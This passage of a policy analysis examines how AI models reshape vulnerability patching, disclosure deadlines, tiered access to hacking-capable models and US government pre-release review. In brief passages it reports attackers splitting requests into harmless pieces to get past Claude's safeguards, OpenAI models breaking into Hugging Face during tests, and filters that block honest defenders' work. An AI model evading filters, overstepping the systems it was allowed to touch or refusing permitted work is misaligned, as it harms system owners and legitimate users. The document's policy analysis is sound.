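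VulnCheck is right about the backlog, but its numbers are a poor guide to Glasswing as a whole. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, which excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

Companies seem to repair their own code much faster. Customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses in the first three weeks after its release. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. For open-source projects, Anthropic found in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

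Anthropic has decided to put more pressure on those responsible for fixing flaws. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will normally publish serious ones after 30 days and others after 45, rather than waiting 90 days. It will also share full technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45. It is shortening the deadlines because it thinks a flaw one model can find will probably not stay secret for three months.

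If the chance that attackers will find a flaw on their own has risen as much as Anthropic believes, shorter disclosure deadlines make sense for flaws with a patch. Publishing a flaw that has no patch is harder to defend. Users have nothing to install, so publication adds to the danger unless attackers were certain to find the flaw anyway. The policy can still help if the deadline makes projects patch sooner. That is plausible for a company with staff to spare, but less so for volunteers who have already asked for fewer reports.

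Installation is the stage with the least public evidence. Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws only until they are patched, and warns that users may not have installed the patch. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine. If owners take that long to install a patch that took two weeks to write, fixing a flaw takes three and a half months after it leaves the checking queue. Attackers may speed up more than owners do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI could replace the skilled labour that has so far limited the number of attacks, while slow organisations still depend on people to upgrade their systems.

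### What the government has taken on

A government could help most with checking vulnerability reports and installing patches, since AI companies already pay for much of the searching. Section 2 of the June 2026 executive order touches on all stages of this process.

The most novel part is a clearinghouse for software flaws. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. The clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning so that organisations don't duplicate each other's work. It is also to confirm flaws, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the purpose as finding and repairing flaws "at scale".

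This is a sensible way to handle the queue. AISLE and Anthropic both spent effort on the same OpenSSL flaw, and with a shared list, the later finder would have known to look elsewhere. Shared reviewers could also filter out false reports before they reach volunteers. But a central list of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for foreign spies, and companies may hesitate to contribute when the NSA, which uses flaws for its own spying, helps to run it.

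The order also gave CISA 30 days to issue directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey, and to expand its services. CISA must help state and local authorities and small operators get security tools, which can include covered frontier models where appropriate. The order told budget officials to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools that detect flaws, and gave the government's personnel office 60 days to widen its hiring of security specialists. The whole order depends on Congress having provided the money.

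A rural hospital cannot do much with a model that finds flaws, because other companies wrote the software it runs. It can report a flaw in its patient records system but not repair it. It would benefit more from having someone install updates, test that the equipment still works afterwards and turn on two-step login. The order's phrase "tools and services" is broad enough to include such help, but whether hospitals get it depends on how CISA spends its money.

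Officials have described progress only in general terms. On 29 September the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that the government was working with infrastructure operators to deploy models as quickly as possible and that he believed the effort was "functioning well". *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports no figures from him on how many hospitals or utilities the effort had reached, and no remarks about the clearinghouse, which was due at the start of July. It would be useful to publish how many flaws the clearinghouse has confirmed and what share of the affected systems have since been patched.

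### Making flaws rarer

Patching removes flaws one at a time, after someone has found them. Defenders would gain more from software with fewer flaws to begin with. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, this lowers N instead of raising D, and it works even on flaws that no defender has found.

The simplest way for defenders to use a head start is to check code before release. If a developer fixes a flaw at that stage, users don't need to install a patch, and attackers can't learn of the flaw by studying one. Anthropic reported in June that many Glasswing partners already used Mythos Preview for such checks. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively if they can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers add new ones. Checks before release help defenders find flaws and reduce the number of new ones in released software.

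Defenders can also rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages. A lot of older software is written in C, which lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data, or use memory after giving it up. Attackers exploit such errors to take over machines. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of these errors by refusing to compile the faulty code or by stopping the program before it can do damage.

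Anthropic's dashboard gives a rough idea of the possible gain. About two-thirds of the roughly 95 catalogued flaws it lists are memory errors of these kinds. That probably overstates their share of all flaws, because automatic tools can confirm memory errors, which makes them easier for models to find. The other flaws would survive a rewrite. One of the most serious, in the encryption library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine. The mistake was in the logic of the check, and a programmer could make it in any language.

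For a long time, rewriting software was too expensive for most projects. Anthropic lists it among the tasks that models can now do. But a rewrite can introduce mistakes, and users still have to switch to the new version.

Formal verification goes further than testing by using mathematical proof. A programmer states exactly what a program must never do, and a computer checks a proof that it never does it. The proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, not just the inputs that someone tries. The method used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing flaws it found.

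These proofs are an advance, but each one guarantees only what its statement covers. One shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or programs that run several tasks at once. A proof about memory would also have missed the wolfSSL mistake. A proof could have caught it only if someone had thought to state the rule about certificates. And 123 libraries is a small number compared with the thousand or more projects that Anthropic has scanned. The best candidates for proof are small libraries that many programs use, since one proof there protects many systems.

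### Equipment that owners can hardly patch

An industrial controller is a small, rugged computer that opens valves, starts pumps or runs a production line. Owners often keep one for decades. They may have to stop the plant to update it, and a faulty update could damage machinery or hurt someone, so they wait for a planned shutdown or never update it. Some makers have closed or stopped supporting the model. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw in such a product "immortal" because it will never be patched.

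In the invented example, if only a tenth of owners install each patch, defenders remove 3% of the exposure. Another 27% remains, and the public patches show attackers where to look. By the rule above, a patch then helps only if attackers had at least a 90% chance of finding the flaw anyway. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic result also does not hold here, because it requires that a defender who finds a flaw can stop its use. When defenders cannot, more searching by both sides gives attackers more flaws to use.

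Anthropic's new deadlines make an exception for this problem, and the company will agree on a separate timetable with the maker when critical infrastructure needs longer. The extra time delays publication but does not protect the plant if an adversary finds the flaw independently. Even a patch may not help much, because many older controllers obey any correctly formatted command, and an attacker who can reach them does not need a flaw.

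Owners can do more by controlling what reaches the equipment. They can filter the commands sent to a controller so that only the few the plant uses get through, and disconnect it from the office network where they don't need the connection. The ordinary computers in between are easier to patch, and they can be an obstacle to attackers, as they were at first for Mythos Preview in the British tests. A newer version got through, so this protection works only if owners keep those computers up to date. CISA's advice to practise running a plant in isolation addresses the remaining risk.

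Some equipment has to be replaced. Cairncross named incentives to replace old, unsupported systems as a key part of the government's work, though a less "sexy" one than AI. If a town's water pumps run on controllers that will never get another patch, money for new controllers would probably do more for its safety than early access to any AI model.

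## Giving vetted defenders the strongest models first

Step 5 of the argument is that decisions about who may use the strongest models can preserve defenders' head start or help them use it. So far companies have mostly tried differential access, which gives defenders more access than the public. The developer must then decide who counts as a defender, which is hard because penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weak points, ask models for much the same help as thieves do.

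### The policy and its alternatives

Policy researchers worked out the idea in 2025, when models were much weaker at hacking. They proposed that the more dangerous a model's skills are, the more its developer should restrict it. For modest skills, a developer can *promote access* by letting anyone use the model, perhaps even publishing its files, and encouraging defenders to adopt it. For riskier skills, it can *manage access* by checking who users are and unlocking particular abilities for those who pass. For the most dangerous skills, it can *deny by default*, so that only a few selected defenders get the model or, in the extreme case, only the developer and governments.

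The researchers also sorted defenders by how much depends on them and how well they could use and guard a powerful model. *Keystone defenders*, such as the maker of a common operating system, rank high on both. *Low-maturity critical actors*, such as a small hospital, provide a vital service but have few specialists. *Force multipliers*, such as independent flaw hunters, run nothing vital but make many other people safer. Under this scheme, the most dangerous models go mainly to keystone defenders, and the small hospital benefits indirectly by installing those defenders' patches or using a service that someone else runs. A government could, for instance, keep a very capable model to itself and use it to carry out test attacks for organisations that ask.

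Delaying a model's release for everyone gives the developer time to improve its safeguards, but outside defenders gain no head start because they cannot use the model either. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI postponed its model Astra because it had reached "critical" hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The company released it on 3 September. Under general release with safeguards, everyone gets the same filtered model on the same day, so defenders have an advantage only if the filters obstruct attackers more than they obstruct defenders.

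### From a short list to an application form

Project Glasswing began as a clear case of denying access by default. ToolHalla's *Project Glasswing April 2026* lists the launch partners as Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and let them scan open-source code as well as their own. Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits would have paid for about 5,000 searches the size of the one on OpenBSD. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

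On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, which it chose because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, health care and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, which would mean expanding the list about a thousandfold.

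Anthropic said on 2 June that it could not yet sell the model to everyone because no developer it knew of had robust enough safeguards. The announcement made general sale sound some way off, but the company began selling Fable 5 to everyone a week later.

Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable's filters block much of the advanced security work that Mythos does for vetted users. The public gets the model's programming skill, and Anthropic does not have to train a weaker model for them. However, the arrangement depends entirely on the filters, because anyone who bypasses them has roughly the same access as a Mythos user. Approval for security work relaxes only the hacking safeguards, so the usual filters on dangerous biology still apply to a vetted bank.

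OpenAI took a broader approach from the start. It announced its programme in February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April, anyone who passed stricter identity checks could get more capable tools, while Anthropic was still supplying only its short list, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

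OpenAI also trains separate models for security work. It released the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, first to a limited number of Red customers (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). OpenAI says the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, wrote exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, and beats GPT-6 Astra at most security tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Special training does not always help. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, and OpenAI attributes the lower score to Cyber's shorter reports.

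Anthropic's application scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, used to have a single level of access, which covered only the company's less capable models. Since October it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak describe the current terms.

| Tier | Work it is for | Who may apply | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
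| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Much the same as Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Normal safeguards on the newest models |
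| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

In April, fewer than a hundred organisations could use a Mythos model. Now anyone with a paid Claude plan, a passport and a believable account of their security work can apply for access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. OpenAI, which was less strict than Anthropic with individuals in the spring, is now stricter with its newest models. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which, with its safeguards off, solved the hardest British test network.

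### Why filters refuse honest people

A filter works from what someone asks for, but what separates a tester from a thief is the system owner's permission. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, small files that keep a user logged in. A tester could use the program to show an employer what a stolen laptop would expose, while a thief could use it on the stolen laptop itself. Both could word the request the same way, and the thief could falsely claim to have permission.

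Honest requests also far outnumber hostile ones. If one exploit request in a thousand comes from an attacker, a filter that stops 95% of hostile requests and 5% of honest ones will block about 50 honest requests for every hostile one. Loosening the filter lets more attackers through, and tightening it blocks even more defenders. Attackers can also split a job into harmless-looking pieces, as the Chinese hackers who used Claude did.

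Vetting gives the developer information about users that their requests don't contain. If checks on applicants keep out nearly all attackers, the developer can trust the remaining users with much more.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much difference this can make on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login check or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards. Blue access raised the figure only to 2.0%, because it removes the filters around the model but not the model's training to refuse. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

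OpenAI wrote this test using requests that an ordinary model should mostly refuse, so it does not measure how often a model refuses requests from a hospital's security team. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates at all the leading companies. Anthropic warns that its filters will block some permitted work, even for approved users, while it refines them.

### Who does the vetting, and what they ask for

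The AI companies decide which defenders get access. Organisations applying to OpenAI may first have to prove to Persona, an identity-checking company, that they are a real business. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI then considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee access. These criteria are reasonable, but an applicant could not use them to predict OpenAI's decision.

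Anthropic is more specific about who qualifies for Red Team Access. A company with its own testers must show that it runs a serious security programme, such as by holding a recognised certificate or having run a scheme for at least a year that pays outsiders to report flaws. It must also name the team and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. For Specialized Access, the US government helps review every applicant.

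Each tier also has security conditions. Defense Access requires two-step login and software keys that applicants replace at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will require login methods that resist phishing. Red Team Access adds company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing connections and background checks on staff. For each tier, the organisation declares that it meets the conditions.

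These rules are good at establishing that an applicant exists and can do the work, but much worse at establishing its intentions. A foreign intelligence service could register a small testing firm, wait a year and hire two certified testers who don't know who really owns it. Monitoring is therefore as important as the initial check, and Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep records of their use.

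### Four difficult applicants

A volunteer who maintains a library inside thousands of products, as Log4j's maintainers did, can apply for Defense Access as an individual. They need a government photo ID and must pay for Mythos by use on the cheapest plan. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers with the bill.

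Maintainers who have already asked Anthropic to slow down its reports may have little use for a tool that produces more. OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which it runs with the security company Trail of Bits, is closer to what they need because experts check the findings and test patches before the maintainer decides what to accept. Patch the Planet has 41 projects under review, a tiny share of important free software.

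A small water utility is also eligible for Defense Access, but it may fail the security conditions. If its staff share passwords and have no two-step login, it must fix those problems first, which would probably improve its security more than the model would. The utility also has little code of its own to scan and perhaps nobody to read the results. It is better to help it through people who already know its equipment.

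*Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) describes a scheme of this kind. Accenture, the industrial security firm Dragos and the training organisation SANS will give up to 500 American utilities free tools, installation and training, worth about $20,000 per utility. Any utility with under $100 million in annual revenue qualifies, which the organisers say covers 97% of utilities. Attackers have already breached more than 100 American water utilities.

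A London security firm with clients in both Britain and China is a harder case. Approval to use Mythos on its own systems does not cover work for clients, which requires a separate application to Anthropic. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff run the model and the client sees only a finished report. This keeps Mythos away from the client but does not control where the report goes, and Chinese law requires companies to tell the state about certain flaws. Little harm follows if the report covers a mistake in the client's own website, but if it covers an unpatched flaw in a product that British hospitals also use, the firm may have given a rival government a zero-day.

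An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) partly indicated how the company would judge the London firm. It listed the risks that someone might divert the capability or that a government might compel access, and the question of whom the work ultimately serves. Anthropic also promised extra caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The current version no longer has this list, so the firm now has less guidance. Under a sensible rule, Anthropic would assess each job separately. It would approve work on the Chinese client's website, but would approve work on the shared product only if the product's maker is told of any flaw first.

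An independent researcher can join Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, which stops someone with a stolen password from logging in. Neither company normally lets individuals into the tiers for writing exploits. So a researcher can use Mythos to confirm that a flaw is real, but may have to stop before showing how much damage it could do, and software makers sometimes don't take a flaw seriously until they see that. A three-person consultancy could qualify for more access than a brilliant researcher working alone. The rule makes some sense because the companies can investigate a business more easily than a person, but a public record of responsibly reported flaws is better evidence of good intent than a business registration.

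### Large firms first, small ones later

Many critics object that differential access helps those who need help least. The launch partners included several of the richest companies in the world. They had almost five months with Mythos Preview before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for download, a model that nearly matched it at writing exploits. The organisations that joined in June had about three months. The application programme did not offer Mythos until October, by which time anyone could download GLM-5.3.

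Starting with the large firms is right for shared software, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is protected from it. This does not help with weaknesses specific to one hospital, such as a badly configured server or a forgotten account. There is also a commercial objection, since early use of the best model probably gave CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, an advantage over smaller rivals that had to wait.

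Running costs widen the gap. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), slightly less than Mythos Preview did. A large bank can easily afford a search like the one on OpenBSD, which cost just under $20,000, but most volunteers can't. Prices for a given level of skill fall quickly, but by the time defenders who wait for a lower price can afford that skill, attackers can too.

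The companies have responded with subsidies. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States with water and power operators, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. OpenAI had by then approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the money takes the form of credits, access and training, not cash. OpenAI values its product at its own prices, so the offer costs it less than $1 billion and also wins it customers.

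OpenAI hopes that defenders will use up the $1 billion within six months, or by about March 2027. After that, a town that has built its security around the model will need another grant or a larger budget. The most promising part may be a small pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares warnings and support among thousands of American public bodies. The pilot combines the model with training and hands-on help, which defenders with less developed security programmes lack more than they lack software.

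### A list of users is a list of targets

Differential access also makes Anthropic's partners targets for thieves. Thieves can break into a partner, or a partner's supplier, instead of Anthropic itself. The unauthorised group that Just Security reported on had already reached Mythos through a vendor. A spy service with such access would keep quiet and use the model as much as it dared.

As more defenders get access, attackers quickly gain more ways to reach the model. Anthropic said in October that Glasswing's members would move to Specialized Access, which allows 25 users per organisation. If all 200 or so organisations used every place, about 5,000 people could use the least restricted version of Mythos. Some might be impostors, since North Korea places technicians in Western companies under false names. The records Anthropic keeps to catch misuse are also a target, because they may describe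 flaws that members have not yet fixed.

Anthropic's newer conditions would limit some of this damage. The extortion ring that stole a victim's access key used it for about three weeks, and a key that expires after seven days would have cut that to one week. Red Team and Specialized users cannot use such keys at all. But a developer cannot fully address both theft and the exclusion of small defenders, because each added user creates another opportunity for theft. Tiers are a compromise, with many people in the least dangerous tier and few in the most dangerous. This works only if the lowest tier is safe enough to tolerate some theft, and no company has published evidence on whether it is.

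Vetting users also doesn't prevent a model from misbehaving while it works for an honest user. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's tests. Johnson reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident to teach it to stay within the systems its user names. Johnson also reports that the model checks in with the company more often during high-risk work. The danger is greater in the restricted tiers, where the model is more skilled and has fewer filters.

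### Private decisions about public safety

If civilian software is a matter of national security, it is odd that two companies with their own interests choose who may use the best tools to defend it. Anthropic sells a code scanner and also decides which security firms may build products on Mythos. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model instructions. This may be prudent, but it also means less competition for its scanner.

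Trust in OpenAI suffered in the autumn for a related reason. According to Johnson, the company told Blue members that it would use data from their personal account sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Security researchers feared they would be training their own competitor. OpenAI then said that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

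The two companies also apply different criteria for access. OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users, while Anthropic said in October that it was more cautious about firms that mainly serve such customers. A contractor for a European police force might pass one company's review and fail the other's, although the danger to the public is much the same.

In the companies' defence, somebody had to choose the first users within weeks, and in April only Anthropic knew what its model could do. A developer can also spot and stop misuse faster than a ministry could, and a defender refused by one company can try the other. None of this requires the companies to have the final say over who gets access. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion, and in its guide it tells refused applicants to apply again after seven days but not how to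 appeal to anyone outside the company.

An independent appeals process would be an inexpensive improvement, as would yearly figures on how many applicants each company refuses and why. Refused defenders can still download a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission, as Hugging Face did when American safeguards hindered its work. Every wrongly refused defender who does so gets a weaker tool, and the developer learns nothing about how they use it.

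## Government access to models before release

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves which defenders would get their strongest models first. In May 2026, while the White House was drafting an order on the subject, Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat from Connecticut, argued that the government should be among the first to get access. He said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026). The NSA, the American agency for codebreaking and electronic spying, also helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

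Himes was asking only for access, not for a say over release. A government might want to see a model early, help choose who gets it next, or forbid its release. A good reason for early access does not necessarily justify a ban.

### What the state knows and what it answers for

Supporters of a government role argue that only the government knows which of its own systems are exposed and what its adversaries are planning. They add that the government has to answer to the public if a release goes badly.

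The point about exposed systems is strong for classified networks. No developer can test those networks, and if Senator Warner's account of the Mythos exercise is even roughly right, the NSA learned something important by testing them. The point is much weaker for civilian systems, because a power company knows its own equipment better than the NSA does, and most of the code that needs repair belongs to software companies or volunteers. Knowing which systems are weak is also more useful for deciding what to fix first than for deciding whether to hold back a model.

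Intelligence about adversaries could matter more. If spies learned that a Chinese ministry already had a private model as good as Mythos, there would be little reason to delay an American release. But in May, Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* was still urging the intelligence agencies to set up a dedicated team to track adversaries' models and computing power, and to agree on warning signs that would trigger a response. Developers also have some of this information. Anthropic could describe the Chinese and Russian spying campaigns because the hackers were using its service. The government and developers need each other's information, which is a better argument for sharing it than for letting either decide alone.

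Accountability is the best reason to involve the government before a model is released, since the public cannot vote out a company's board. However, voters can only judge decisions they know about. The government also has its own interests, because it buys these models and the NSA uses software flaws for spying.

### The spring dispute over Mythos

Those interests became public in late April, when an unnamed official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to 120. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, the official was worried about misuse, and also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without worsening service for the federal government, including the NSA.

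Unlike the worry about misuse, which concerns everyone's safety, the worry about capacity is about who gets served first, so defending the state can conflict with defending everyone else. If the NSA is checking a military network, a slow model delays that work. But 70 more organisations would also have been looking for flaws, and when one of them repairs a product that federal agencies use, those agencies become safer too. An official who considers only the government's share of the computing power will miss that benefit.

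The evidence for this dispute is thin, because it comes from one anonymous official and nobody has published capacity figures. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, a larger expansion than the one the White House had reportedly opposed.

### How section 3 of the June order works

President Trump signed his executive order the same day. Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the following process.

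1. The agencies build a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the NSA decides what counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets the definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The terms have to cover confidentiality, security and the developer's intellectual property.
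4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

The government's 30 days of access come before even trusted partners get the model, which RUSI calls a "preview before the preview". Open-weight models trail the leading models by 4 to 7 months, so a month is between a seventh and a quarter of the lag. Whether defenders lose that month depends on how adversaries catch up. Those who rely on their own research keep working while the government examines the model, but those who copy a model's answers cannot start until they have access to it.

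A month of access before release is long enough for the government to measure a model's hacking skill, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed only a few hours to take over the hardest British test network. Writing and installing a typical patch takes about three and a half months, so the flaws the model finds can't be fixed in that time. The government can use the month to protect a few vital systems and decide who should get the model next.

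Section 3 ends with the clause ruling out compulsory licences, clearances or permits for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises, so officials keep their powers under other laws, as the export order showed ten days later.

### The 90-day draft

An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government 90 days of access to models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) says that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, reportedly led the opposition. Sacks later called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

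Accounts differ on how strict the draft was. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory review, but Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) describes the planned testing as voluntary. AI companies objected that mandatory tests would slow them down while Chinese rivals faced no similar requirement, and would set a precedent for government control over releases.

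The companies' concern about speed was reasonable, because three months is most of the Chinese lag by the shorter estimate. However, a developer can keep working on its next model while it waits. The longer period would also have improved security less than it might seem, because most owners would not have installed a typical patch within 90 days.

The draft also became part of a dispute within the government over who should test models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, was already testing them by agreement with companies and had just signed up Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The intelligence agencies also wanted to do the testing. Under the signed order, the NSA makes the decision, and the Commerce Department is only one of the bodies officials consult.

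### The framework since August

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. The order requires secrecy only for the test and the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the final version with a larger group. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists those three companies, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia as participants.

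People who attended briefings have described some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies should hand over near-final versions, which officials from several agencies review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed records of who uses it.

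That last condition could slow AI companies' work, because they use their newest models to write code and do research. A month of restricted use might set a developer back more than a month's delay in sales. The condition would also address companies' use of their own unreleased models, which many proposals for oversight have overlooked, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the summer's break-ins. But if a developer never plans to release a model, there is no release date from which to count back 30 days. Rosen and Covino had warned in May that testing agreements built around release could miss a company's most powerful models.

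The framework leaves out open-weight models. On the day developers learned this, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). The exclusion makes some sense, because Chinese developers would not submit their models to the NSA, and rules that bound only American developers would put them at a disadvantage. But early access is most useful when a release can't be reversed, as with open-weight models.

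Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that access could mean anything from an ordinary subscription to a copy run on government computers. Kosiba did not name a company that had handed over an unreleased model, and it is unclear from his remarks whether the programme was fully running. At about the same time, people inside the AI companies told reporters they still did not know which types of model the government would review, according to the broadcaster KQ2.

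Members of Congress from both parties have criticised the process. In late June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI has since published results on Chinese models, so any such ban was not total. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quotes Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complaining in July of "far too much confusion" in the vetting process. Another Democrat, Lori Trahan, is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight to a civilian body. Nolan quotes her saying the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

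In October the White House started another body, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force will build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and failed safeguards. It also commissioned a study of AI risks, including those to critical infrastructure. Its 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027, and attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

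### December's reports of secret vetoes

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, suggests that the government had gone well beyond the order. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about surprisingly fast progress on the mathematics that protects encrypted data. The companies had not broken modern encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

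This episode is good evidence that companies and the state need to talk before a discovery becomes public. The companies had found the weakness, but the NSA could warn every owner of an affected system with an authority no company has. In early December, it urged an immediate move to newer encryption. But a request to pause research goes beyond section 3, which covers access to models and the choice of early users.

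VandeHei also reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several" of them. He does not name the models or give the officials' reasons. Two days later, the NSA denied slowing advances in technology and said it was helping the companies defend themselves (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The denial is too general to settle whether officials held back particular models.

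If VandeHei is right, officials have privately used something close to the power that the order publicly disclaims. The public record does not show whether companies took officials' advice about a danger or gave way because they feared for their contracts. In the second case, officials would in effect have refused them a licence.

### Guarding the models from theft

Early access to a model is of little use if an adversary steals it in the meantime. On 5 June Trump signed a second document, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mostly concerns how the military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. It also gave the defence and energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American models. The agencies may share intelligence about threats,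 help vet staff, stage joint test attacks and improve the security of data centres. The memorandum also mentions distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers.

The state's claim to special knowledge is strong when the threat is foreign espionage against AI companies. A company can check a job applicant's references, but only a government is likely to know that the applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. Rosen and Covino judged in May that most leading AI companies were vulnerable to highly capable attackers. The NSA said in a December statement that foreign services were "actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people".

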